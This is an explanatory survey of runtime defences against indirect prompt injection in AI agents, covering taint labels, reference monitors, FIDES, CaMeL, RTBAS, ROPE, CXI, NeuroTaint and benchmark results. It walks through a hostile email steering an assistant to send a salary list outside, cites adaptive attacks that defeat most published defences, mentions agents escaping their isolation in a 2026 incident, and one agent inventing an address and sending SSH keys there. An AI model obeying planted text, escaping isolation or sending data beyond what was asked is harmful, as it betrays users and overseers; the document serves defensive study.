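# Runtime monitoring and taint tracking for tightening AI agent permissions after a prompt injection

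## How does hostile text take over an agent, and where can a defence step in?

An AI agent is a language model that outside software runs in a loop. The model picks a tool, the software runs it and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. The tools might search a mailbox, open a file, fetch a web page or pay a bill. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in content the agent will read, meant to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and included assistants that read and send email among the possible targets.

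While an agent is running, the software around it can follow where untrusted text goes (taint tracking), watch for signs that the text is steering the agent (runtime monitoring), and reduce the agent's permissions mid-task (permission tightening). These defences all depend on the details of the agent's loop.

### The loop and the single stream

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, divides the agent's loop into six steps. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents from a database, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. Software outside the model executes the call. The result is added to the context, the running text that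 the model reads before each step, and the loop repeats.

The model only produces text, so it never accesses the mailbox directly. It can affect the world only when an ordinary program reads one of its tool calls and carries it out.

Hostile text can take over an agent because a language model has no enforced separation between commands and data. By contrast, a processor can refuse to execute memory that holds data, and a database can accept a query and the user's input separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, points out that a model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the body of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), with no separation by source. Markers divide the sequence into roles such as system, user and tool result, and developers train models to rank tool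 results lowest. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the ranking is a learned tendency that nothing enforces.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how weak that tendency can be. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. In a test conversation about gardening, the markers made almost no difference to how the probes classified passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning. These passages scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that labelled them as user text. This test covered one conversation on one model, but the same measure also predicted whether real attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents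 leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as two ways of capitalising a field name, and varied only how each line arrived. With both lines in one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the decided cases, depending on the model. With the lines in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23 to 63%. When an operator's policy at the top of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model usually followed the later lines, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted. At most 2.92% of the replies flagged or hedged the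 conflict. These tests weren't attacks, and the sample leaves out the leading closed models. Still, an operator can't rely much on an instruction's priority if moving a line can change it.

Agents need to follow some of the instructions in tool results, so banning them all would not solve the problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to summarise a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and sensibly summarises both. Tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, as it is meant to.

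### An email to Dana

Take an assistant with three tools: one reads the user's inbox, one opens the user's files, and one sends email. The user asks it to summarise the unread email and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. One unread message comes from a stranger and asks for a private file, say a list of salaries, to go to an outside address. If the attack works, the run looks like this:

1. The user's request enters the context.
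2. The model calls the inbox tool.
3. The unread messages enter the context, the stranger's among them.
4. The model calls the file tool, and the salary list enters the context.
5. The model calls the email tool, with the outside address as recipient and the list as the body.
6. The model writes the summary, sends it to Dana and reports that the task is done.

The inbox tool is a *source*, a tool whose results may contain text written by an attacker. The email tool is a *sink*, a tool whose use can cause harm. The private data is the salary list and, less obviously, the rest of the inbox. The user's task needs the email tool, so removing it would stop both the attack and the task. Steps 5 and 6 both use this tool and differ only in the recipient and the content. Removing the file tool would not stop the task, which never called for it.

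The simplest failure is that the agent obeys the stranger. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also uses the example of a hostile email in an inbox summary, distinguishes this from two other failures. Private data can slip into a call that the user did ask for, as when salary figures turn up in the summary for Dana. Or the email can contain no command but slant what the model writes about it, in which case no tool call looks wrong.

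### Four points of intervention

**When the text arrives.** Between steps 2 and 3, the software holds the messages and the model has not yet read them. A filter here can inspect the full text and its origin, and can still prevent the whole attack. It can drop the stranger's message, cut a passage, or let the message through with a taint label, which records its untrusted source. But the filter has no evidence of what the text will do to the model. Many honest emails also ask for a file, and the filter has only the wording and sender to distinguish them from an attack.

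**When the model decides.** Once the model has read the messages, a monitor with access to its internals can examine the hidden states, the numbers that the model computes for each token. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured is present before the model starts its reply. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that triggers an extra round of reasoning when it detects such a signal. A monitor at this point can stop the run before any tool call exists, but that also means it has no recipient or file name to check. This option is mainly for whoever runs the model, because customers who rent one over the internet do not normally get its hidden states.

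A defence can step in **just before the tool runs**, when the request has a tool, a recipient and a body, but nothing has left the machine. A check can refuse the file tool at step 4 or the outside address at step 5. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built such a check for OpenClaw, an agent that people run with access to their mail, chat and files. Its rules cover the type of tool, the arguments, any earlier alarms, and whether the session has already touched sensitive material. Each rule returns allow, review (ask a person) or block, and the strictest result applies. The call alone does not show whether the user or the hostile text prompted it, because people also send files to outside addresses on purpose, and the identical call would then be correct.

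**After the tool has run**, the options for defence depend on which tool it was. If the email tool has sent the salary list, software can log the event, warn the user and halt the next call, but it can't get the list back. If the file tool has read the list, the result has yet to reach the model, so software can still mask its contents or record that the session now holds private data, which puts the next outgoing email under a stricter rule. The OpenClaw defence does both, but its masking looks for things like passwords and access keys, not salaries. Every result becomes incoming text for the next round, so checking the result of a tool that brings in data also checks incoming text.

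Wang and colleagues sort the 41 defences in their survey along similar lines: 18 work on text, 7 on the model and 16 on execution. Defences at different points can also be combined. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 cases on five models, including GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 10.7 to 29.6% of the cases. With a text filter and the gate switched on, an agent based on GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the attackers' goals, because the defence either blocked the harmful call or held it for a person to review. The test favoured the defence, since Zhao and colleagues had written seven extra rules for the resources that their own test cases attack, such as crypto wallets and firewall settings. They warn against reading the result as a general safety claim.

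### Detecting, tracking and limiting

People often confuse three different jobs. *Detecting* an injection means judging whether a text, such as an email, is likely to contain an attack. *Tracking* data means recording, for example, that the recipient in a call came from a stranger's email, or that the model had read a stranger's email before it wrote the call. *Limiting* permissions means deciding which calls can run.

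Detection, tracking and permission rules can each exist without the others. A detector may raise an alarm without changing what the agent is allowed to do. A tracker may correctly label the whole context as untrusted while the agent still sends out the salary list. A rule that this task may send email only to Dana stops the theft at step 5, whether or not anything has detected an attack. The rule would hold even if the stranger's text had taken over the model completely, though the stranger could still tamper with what Dana receives. Detection and tracking are useful because they can signal when the permission rule should be strict, so that it need not be strict all the time.

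The permission rule has to sit in software outside the model. If the developer instead writes "never send files to outside addresses" into the system prompt, the model reads the rule as one more piece of text alongside the stranger's, and whether the model follows it depends on the same learned tendency that failed in the first place. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests leaves 1% for an attacker to find, and attackers can try again. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one in a hundred would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An ordinary program that compares the recipient with a list gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the email is.

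Security engineers call such a program a *reference monitor*. It works only if every route to the outside passes through it. If the assistant could also send calendar invitations, it could send the salary list in one, and the rule about email would not apply. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, agents under evaluation broke out of their isolation with no outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this partly as a failure to monitor every route, because restrictions on direct connections did not cover a shared service. The paper also concedes that a monitor enforces only the policy it is given, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that a policy captures what the user meant.

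### What the attacker controls, and how tests keep score

In the usual threat model, the attacker can write emails, web pages or documents that the agent will read, but does not control the model, the tools, the policy or the software that enforces it. The user and the developer are trusted. Qu and colleagues object to the assumption about tools because users now install add-ons from strangers; they cite an audit of 42,447 such add-ons that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. It can also be hard to separate users from outsiders. In the OpenClaw tests, attack messages from unverified members of a group chat succeeded against all five models.

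The attacker may also know the defence. An attack written with that knowledge is called an *adaptive attack*. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three measures recur in the results. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked test tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and researchers report it both without attacks and under attack. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but no utility, so both measures are needed to judge a defence. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that a defence flags or interrupts, and it depends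 on whether those items are single tool calls or whole tasks. The OpenClaw defence interrupted nine of 899 harmless tool calls (1.00%). At that rate, a task of 20 calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one interruption, if false alarms were independent.

Many of the published figures come from two test sets of 2024. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 user tasks across four simulated environments: office work with email and calendar, Slack, travel booking and banking. It pairs each task with every attacker goal for its environment, which makes 629 security cases. The agent works through the whole task, sometimes making as many as 18 tool calls, and fixed code then checks the environment's state to see whether the money moved or the email went out. A case counts towards utility under attack only if the agent solved the task with no harmful side effect, so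 the run above would fail even though Dana got her summary. The set has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). That paper's sample task, summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team lead, is very close to the one here.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a narrower test of what an agent does after it calls the right tool and receives one simulated result containing an attacker's instruction. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, 30 that do direct harm and 32 that steal data, for 1,054 cases. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool, while a theft succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-4 when it was prompted to alternate between reasoning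 and acting. That rate excludes replies that the scoring code could not interpret, which makes little difference for GPT-4 but matters for weaker models that often produce them.

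## How do labels follow untrusted data through an agent?

A taint label is useful only if it stays with the data. Software can easily mark a stranger's email as untrusted when the inbox tool returns it, but what to mark is less obvious once the model has read the email and written something new. Agent defences handle this with methods from older work on military computers and phone apps.

### Labels before language models

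In 1976 Dorothy Denning described security classes as a *lattice*. Every piece of data belongs to a class, and the order of the classes determines which way data may flow, such as from public to secret but not back. Any two classes have a *join*, the lowest class that is at least as restrictive as both. A report that draws on a public document and a secret one belongs to the join of their classes, which is secret.

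A few years earlier, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had written rules for programs that handle military secrets. In the Bell–LaPadula model, a program can't read data above its clearance or write data to a place below it. The ban on writing downwards applies even when the person running the program doesn't want to leak anything, because the program may contain hostile code that its user doesn't know about.

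Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity. In his strict version, a program that does trustworthy work can't read less trustworthy data. In a milder version, the *low-water-mark* policy, the program can read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Labels for agents usually start from the milder version, because an assistant that couldn't open a stranger's email would be of little use.

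TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, used *dynamic taint tracking* to follow private data through ordinary phone apps as they ran. It labeled data such as the phone's location at the source, copied the label whenever an app copied or combined the data, and checked for labels when the app sent something over the network. This works because software can observe every step of an ordinary program. For example, if an app adds a to b and stores the result in c, then c takes the labels of both.

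Labels can't be traced step by step through a language model, since any word it writes may depend on every word it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model's output the join of the labels of everything in its input. This often overstates a text's influence on the output, but it can't miss any influence that came through the context.

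### Two-part labels and two rules

A label for agents usually has two parts. One part is *trusted* or *untrusted*, depending on whether an attacker could have written or shaped the data. The other is *public* or *secret*. A join is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and secret if either input is secret:

(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)

Neither label on the left is stricter than the other, but the join is stricter than both. Software outside the model then applies two rules:

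1. After each tool call, it joins the label of the result into the context label, which covers everything the model has read so far in the task.
2. Before each tool call, it compares the context label and the labels of the arguments with the policy for that tool, and runs the call only if they satisfy it.

Suppose the assistant meant to summarise the unread email for Dana can use its reading tools in any context but its email tool only in a trusted one. The stranger asks for the salary list in the message, and the model follows the request.

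| What happens | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards | Does the call run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) | No call yet |
| The model reads the inbox | (untrusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) | Yes |
| The model opens the salary list | (trusted, secret) | (untrusted, secret) | Yes |
| The model emails the list to the outside address | None | (untrusted, secret) | No |
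| The model emails the summary to Dana | None | (untrusted, secret) | No |

The agent lost the email tool as soon as the inbox entered the context, before the model had written anything in response. No detector had examined the stranger's message. Reading any untrusted data removes the permission, so an inbox full of honest mail would have had the same effect. As the last row shows, this also prevents Dana from getting her summary.

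The secrecy part of the label can list the people who may read the data, instead of only marking it public or secret. In the scheme that Costa and colleagues use, joining two labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a text that draws on both. A tool may then send data only to people on the list. This rule limits where private data can go, but it doesn't stop hostile text from steering the agent, for example into deleting files. By contrast, a rule that requires only a trusted context lets private data out, on the theory that the user intended any disclosure made in a context free of untrusted text.

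### FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to get the summary to Dana without giving up the two rules. A *planner*, in their terms, is the part of the software that decides after each message whether to query the model, run a tool or finish. The FIDES planner handles a tool result as follows:

1. Each field of the result has its own label, so an email's body can be untrusted while its date is trusted.
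2. If a field would make the context label stricter, FIDES stores it in memory and shows the model only a variable name. The model reads the other fields as usual, and the context label stays where it was.
3. The model can pass the variable name to another tool. FIDES fills in the contents, with their original label, just before the call.
4. The policy check treats the call and its arguments separately, so a trusted call can carry an untrusted message body.

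This is enough to forward an email without reading it. But a model has to read the email to summarise it, so FIDES draws on the *dual-model pattern* that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model with tools doesn't read untrusted text and leaves that to an isolated model without tools. The planner has the isolated model write a summary, receives it as a new variable, and sends the variable's contents to Dana. The planner's context is still trusted, so the call runs. The stranger's instruction has reached only the isolated model, which can't open the salary list. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty.

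Some tasks need more than this because the next action depends on what the email says. Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry if any recent email proposes a meeting. FIDES has the isolated model answer yes or no, and software restricts the output to those two values. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner asks the isolated model for the date and participants, which go into the calendar tool as a variable. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. The email's sender can still get a bogus meeting added to the calendar, but a yes or no is too short to give the planner an instruction.

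However, the labels do not show how many such answers were combined. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so ten answers, which have 1,024 possible combinations, get the same label as one answer.

If neither method is enough, the planner can open the variable and read the text. The context then becomes untrusted, and the ordinary policy determines which tools the planner can still use.

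### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that this kind of tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. The property holds if running the same sequence of tool calls that the agent made on any two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets would leave the public data identical in both. This means that no call in the sequence copied a secret into a public place.

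The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what the choice of calls reveals. If the agent writes to Dana only when a certain name is on the salary list, the email gives away the name without containing it, which is called an implicit flow. A stronger property, *non-interference*, would rule out such flows, but in practice it would bar every tool with public effects once the agent had read a secret. Costa and colleagues considered that too restrictive, and they note that TaintDroid and web browsers also use the weaker property. Their proof also treats the model as a deterministic function and leaves out side channels such as timing.

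### How FIDES did on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with two OpenAI models from 2024. The figures below are the percentages of user tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over five runs. The ordinary planner puts every tool result directly into the context.

| Planner | Model | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | GPT-4o | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
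| Ordinary, with policies | GPT-4o | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | GPT-4o | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary, with policies | o1 | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with policies | o1 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four environments, the policies cut the share of tasks the ordinary GPT-4o planner completed from about 84% to 42%. By hiding text, FIDES raised it to 50% with GPT-4o, and to 61% with o1 because o1 handled the variables better. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, and in one Slack task it unnecessarily listed all the channels, which made its own context untrusted.

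Other failures were intended. Many banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, and the policies block the payment once the agent has read the file. FIDES did worse than the ordinary planner on travel tasks because the policies allowed many travel tools even in an untrusted context, so they didn't hold the ordinary planner back.

With no policies in force, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner was then free to open a variable and continue. With policies in force, AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected them and counted none, because AgentDojo sometimes scores a blocked call as a success and some attacker goals, such as making the agent recommend a particular hotel in its reply, break no policy. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies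 as written. It also does not cover the yes-or-no queries, because the researchers left the output restriction out of the version they tested.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, takes the dual-model pattern further by separating the plan from the data. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the email task, the program might have three lines: read the inbox, have an isolated model summarise it, and send the result to Dana. The program is already written when the agent reads the stranger's message, so the message can't add a fourth line that opens the salary list. Each value also carries a *capability*, a record of its source, which rules can use to stop the value from reaching a particular tool.

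FIDES lets its model choose the next call after each result, whereas CaMeL fixes the program at the start. CaMeL's approach suits tasks whose steps the request already determines, but it is a poor fit for "do what John's email asks", because the steps are in the email. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer test set whose 60 tasks force the agent to replan, and CaMeL completed none of them. The paper was testing a rival design, and AgentDyn concentrates on replanning, which is CaMeL's weak point, so the result does not show how CaMeL performs on tasks with predictable steps.

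### Label creep, and screening what matters

Joins can only make a label stricter. Suppose that in the morning the agent looks up a café's opening hours on a public web page, and in the afternoon, in the same session, the user dictates a message to Dana and asks the agent to send it. The user wrote the whole message, but the context has been untrusted since the agent read the web page, so the email tool won't send it. Reader lists shrink in the same way. If the agent reads one email that only Ana and the user may read, and then another that only Ben and the user may read, only the user is left on the list, and the agent can't even answer Ana about her own email. The spread of restrictive labels until they block ordinary work is called *label creep*.

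*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies on the observation that a model's next step usually depends on only part of its context. Before each step, a *dependency screener* picks out the passages that the step needs. RTBAS joins the labels of only those passages, blanks out every passage whose label is not covered by the joined label, and then lets the model write a tool call. In the café case, the screener should pick the dictated message and skip the web page. If it does, RTBAS hides the page from the model, the label stays trusted and the email goes out.

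The blanking makes the screener's mistakes less dangerous. If the screener wrongly skips the stranger's email, the model never sees it. If the screener wrongly selects the email, the label becomes untrusted and the policy applies in full. A bad screener therefore leaves the model without information it needs or causes needless questions to the user. However, because the blanking depends on a passage's label rather than its relevance, once a step needs one untrusted passage, all other passages with the same label stay visible too.

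Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One prompts a second language model to identify which numbered passages are relevant. The other uses a small open model to measure how strongly each passage bears on a draft of the next output, and a small neural network then classifies each passage as relevant or not based on those measurements. They trained that network on 40 AgentDojo cases, and it was 81% accurate on test data.

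RTBAS asks the user for approval only when the joined label violates the tool's policy. For example, a user might ask the agent to find a lamington recipe online and buy the special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted page, and no screening can make that purchase trusted, so the user decides whether to allow it.

On AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. Utility under attack fell by less than 1% with the model judge and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with the screener. These runs had no user, and RTBAS skipped any call it would have asked a user to approve, as if the user had always refused. Utility fell most on the Slack tasks, to 22% with the judge and 33% with the screener, because many of them act on web pages. On the banking tasks, the judge roughly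 doubled the running time, from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds, and the cost, from 1.5 to 3.2 cents.

A smaller test looked at the questions themselves. Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks about payments, flights and shopping, with private data in the context, and judged by hand when the agent ought to ask. Asking before every call was unnecessary in 30% of the cases. The model judge cut this to 8% and the attention screener to 16%, and each failed to ask in 11%. In those cases the call usually went ahead with the private data blanked out, which protects the data but can ruin the task. (The written definitions of the two error rates are the wrong way round, but the results for always asking and never asking show which is which.)

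### ROPE checks where each argument came from

Hiding text from the model can create new errors, even without an attacker. Ma and colleagues describe a run with PFI, another defence that masks untrusted data, in which the user wanted SSH keys sent to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. The model couldn't see the address, so it made one up and sent the keys there.

ROPE lets the model read everything and drops the context label. Instead, it checks the arguments that can do harm, such as the recipient of an email or the payee of a transfer. Each has a default rule about where its value may come from. When a task begins, a second language model, the *router*, reads the user's request and adjusts the rules to it, without seeing any untrusted content. The rules can accept values from three kinds of place:

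- the user's request and the user's own identity, such as their email address
- content from a source that the request names and the platform has authenticated, such as a verified sender
- protected fields of the user's own records, such as the platform's log of past orders

The router can also restrict an argument to one value or leave it unrestricted, as it would for the wording of an email. Before a call that changes something, ordinary code checks that each guarded value appears as a whole in one of the accepted texts. For example, an address at notevil.com in a trusted email doesn't make evil.com an allowed value.

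For the summary task, the router would allow only Dana's address as the recipient. The call to the outside address fails because that address occurs only in the stranger's message, while the call to Dana runs even though the model has read the whole inbox. But the body is free text, so if the stranger's message causes the model to paste the salary list into the summary, ROPE will still let the summary go to Dana.

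On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent with no defence completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Among the other defences that kept attacks rare, DRIFT had the highest task completion, at 18.3%. Much of ROPE's advantage in task completion came from the router. With the default rules alone, the agent completed 25.0% of tasks and no attack succeeded.

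The router in these tests was a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8. Replacing it with Gemini-3-Flash raised the attack success rate to 5.8%, because the weaker router loosened more rules than it should have. When ROPE ignored every change that loosened a rule, attacks failed again, but the agent completed only 15 to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 successful attacks across AgentDyn and three AgentDojo environments, for all the models they tested. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, where there is no tool call to check. In 21, it was in the content of a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link. In the other seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

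The same problem makes legitimate tasks fail. When a user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it, ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. An origin check can't distinguish the real number from a forged one on the same page.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity asks why a value was chosen

ROPE checks where a value occurs, but not how the model chose it. If the user's request mentions both Dana and Eli, hostile text could cause the model to write to the wrong one, and the address would still pass the check. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats such a choice as untrusted even when every character of the value comes from a trusted list. Its design, CXI, requires separate authority for each protected field of a call, for the effect of any payload such as a code patch, and for making the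 call at all.

His main example is a coding agent that reads the log of a failed automated test, which an attacker may have influenced. The agent can find the path of the file to repair in the log. To use that path, it needs a *typed release*, in which trusted code checks that the text is a permitted file path and releases it only for the file path field. The log can't fill the field that records a manager's approval, whatever text it contains. The agent can still quote the log in a comment, where it is treated as plain data. If another agent later reads the comment, the text is untrusted again.

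Authority to make the call matters when every field is fine but the call should not happen, for instance when the call comes from an instruction in the log to retry a deployment ten times. CXI issues a permission for one particular action and uses it up before the action runs. Under such a policy, the email assistant would need a new permission for each email to Dana.

CXI establishes what influenced a field by controlling the model's input when it writes that field. On an open-weight model, the software can generate each protected field from an input that contains only trusted data and valid releases. With a model behind a company's interface, the host can restrict what it sends but cannot see what happens inside. This approach resembles the dual-model pattern, applied to each field separately.

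Santos-Grueiro found that no unauthorised field, effect or call reached execution in 400 episodes of repository work. The agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software could not parse the model's output, 61 because the change was not authorised, and 35 because the change ran but didn't solve the task. In a separate test of what models propose before the gate, 196 of 300 proposals contained an unauthorised field. In another test, a check that only verified the format of a call let unauthorised actions through in all 192 cases.

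### Who sets the first labels?

All of these systems compute later labels from earlier ones, so an error in the first labels carries through. FIDES needs a label on every field that a tool returns. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's own attacks targets it, but a real deployment has no list of where attacks will appear. No attacks succeeded in these tests, which shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but the tests did not measure how often an administrator would label fields correctly.

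Zhong and colleagues labelled AgentDojo by a general principle, marking text from outside sources as untrusted without looking at the individual test cases. One attack in the office environment got past the labels because it was in text the user had supposedly written, which RTBAS treated as trusted. They also assume that passing data through tools doesn't give it the wrong label. If one tool can send private messages and another returns sent messages marked as public, a secret can come back labelled as public.

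ROPE relies on the platform to identify senders correctly and to keep the user's records clean. If an attacker takes over Dana's account, her messages still arrive with a valid stamp, and ROPE will accept values from them whenever the request names her as a source. ROPE also needs a complete table of dangerous arguments, since it doesn't check arguments missing from the table. For records that the agent can change, Ma and colleagues prove that the trusted fields stay trusted if every value written to them has passed a check at least as strict as any later use requires.

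CXI rejects any field whose origin or class is unknown, so a missing label blocks work rather than creating a vulnerability, but a wrong label can still create one. Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields, 85 of them protected, across 24 tools and other sinks. His first audit of these policies produced 18 findings, including unprotected payloads that could change a system's behaviour and approvals in free text. A later run listed nine high-severity and nine medium-severity findings, but he counted none as a final blocker for the policies he tested.

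## How can a system tell that untrusted text caused an action?

A context label shows that the model had read untrusted text before it wrote a tool call, but not whether that text influenced the call. Once the assistant has read the inbox, its email to the outside address and its summary for Dana have the same context label, although the stranger prompted only the email. To distinguish them, software can look for traces of the stranger's text in the call or test what the agent would have done without that text.

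### Explicit, implicit and delayed flows

Exact tracking like TaintDroid's fails inside a language model because the model paraphrases what it reads, acts on text without copying it, and saves text for later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a type of flow for each of these behaviors.

In an *explicit flow*, content from a source reaches the arguments of a sink, either word for word or rephrased. If an email says that the Leeds office shuts on Friday, and the summary for Dana mentions a closure at the end of the week, the email's information has reached the summary in almost entirely different words.

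In an *implicit flow*, the text affects whether the agent makes a call, or which call it makes, but none of the text appears in the arguments. Suppose the stranger's email asks for pay figures without naming a file, and the assistant finds and opens the salary list. The call's argument is a file name that wasn't in the email. Cai and colleagues count a source's text as influencing a call if replacing that text with neutral content would make the agent drop the call or change its arguments.

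A *delayed flow* passes through stored memory or from one session to another. In one test case, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and copies it into a report three days later, in a new session. A tracker that discards its labels when a session ends can't connect the report to the forecast. The forecast must still reach the report either as content or by influencing a decision, so detecting a delayed flow requires a record that outlasts the session as well as the tests for the other two types.

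### NeuroTaint looks for traces before it asks about causes

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which records an agent's tool calls during a run and analyses them afterwards. The record is a graph with a node for each call, and its edges carry the labels of untrusted sources. When the agent saves text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the label with it, and when a later session retrieves the text, the label comes back too. Retrieval alone raises no alarm. The graph supplies a list of the sources that could have reached each sink call, and NeuroTaint then checks them, starting with the cheapest test:

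1. During the run, NeuroTaint appends a random marker to each source's result. If the marker turns up in the sink's arguments, the agent has copied it from there, and the score is 1.
2. NeuroTaint finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the source and the argument, the longest series of characters or words that occurs in both in the same order. The score is |LCS(source, argument)| / min(|source|, |argument|), and 0.15 is enough for an alarm.
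3. A small model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for text that came out of memory.
4. One hostile paragraph barely changes the embedding of a long web page, so NeuroTaint also compares the argument with the source a few sentences at a time. A chunk has to pass the embedding threshold, with a coverage of at least 0.10.
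5. If none of these tests finds a match, a judge model sees the agent's history twice, once as it was and once with the source's text replaced by a neutral line, such as a statement that the search found nothing. The judge answers whether the agent would still make the call in the second version. If it answers no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

A subsequence can skip characters, so the LCS formula, taken literally, would give almost any short argument a score close to 1 against a long web page, even if the argument didn't come from that page. NeuroTaint presumably counts longer units or unbroken runs, since it raised only one false alarm in tests on 140 ordinary cases without a flow.

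In the email attack, the outside address appears in both the stranger's message and the recipient field, so the LCS test gives that field a score of 1. The judge has to decide whether the message caused the call that opened the salary list. Its answer is a prediction about the agent, and Cai and colleagues don't treat its self-reported confidence as a calibrated probability. NeuroTaint would probably also report the summary for Dana, and that report would be correct by its own definition because content from the inbox reached an outgoing email. The user would still have to decide whether this was harmful.

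### What TaintBench measured

NeuroTaint's developers tested it on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote across 20 software frameworks for building agents. Untrusted content reaches or influences the sink in half of the scenarios, while in the other half a source and a sink both appear but the source does not influence the sink. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Each scenario ran five times, and the majority verdict decided the result.

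NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Its precision (the share of alarms that are right) was 0.921, and its recall (the share of flows found) was 0.935. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, which tracks labels instead of looking for traces of the text. The table gives recall by the kind of evidence each flow left.

| Evidence needed | Flows | NeuroTaint's recall | FIDES's recall |
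|---|---|---|---|
| Marker copied exactly | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Match with part of a long source | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Judge's answer about cause | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

Part of the F1 gap between NeuroTaint and the FIDES baseline comes from how they were compared. FIDES flagged nothing on four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This looks more like a faulty connection to the frameworks than a limit of label tracking. Without those four, FIDES's F1 rises to about 0.58 and NeuroTaint's stays at about 0.93, so most of the gap remains.

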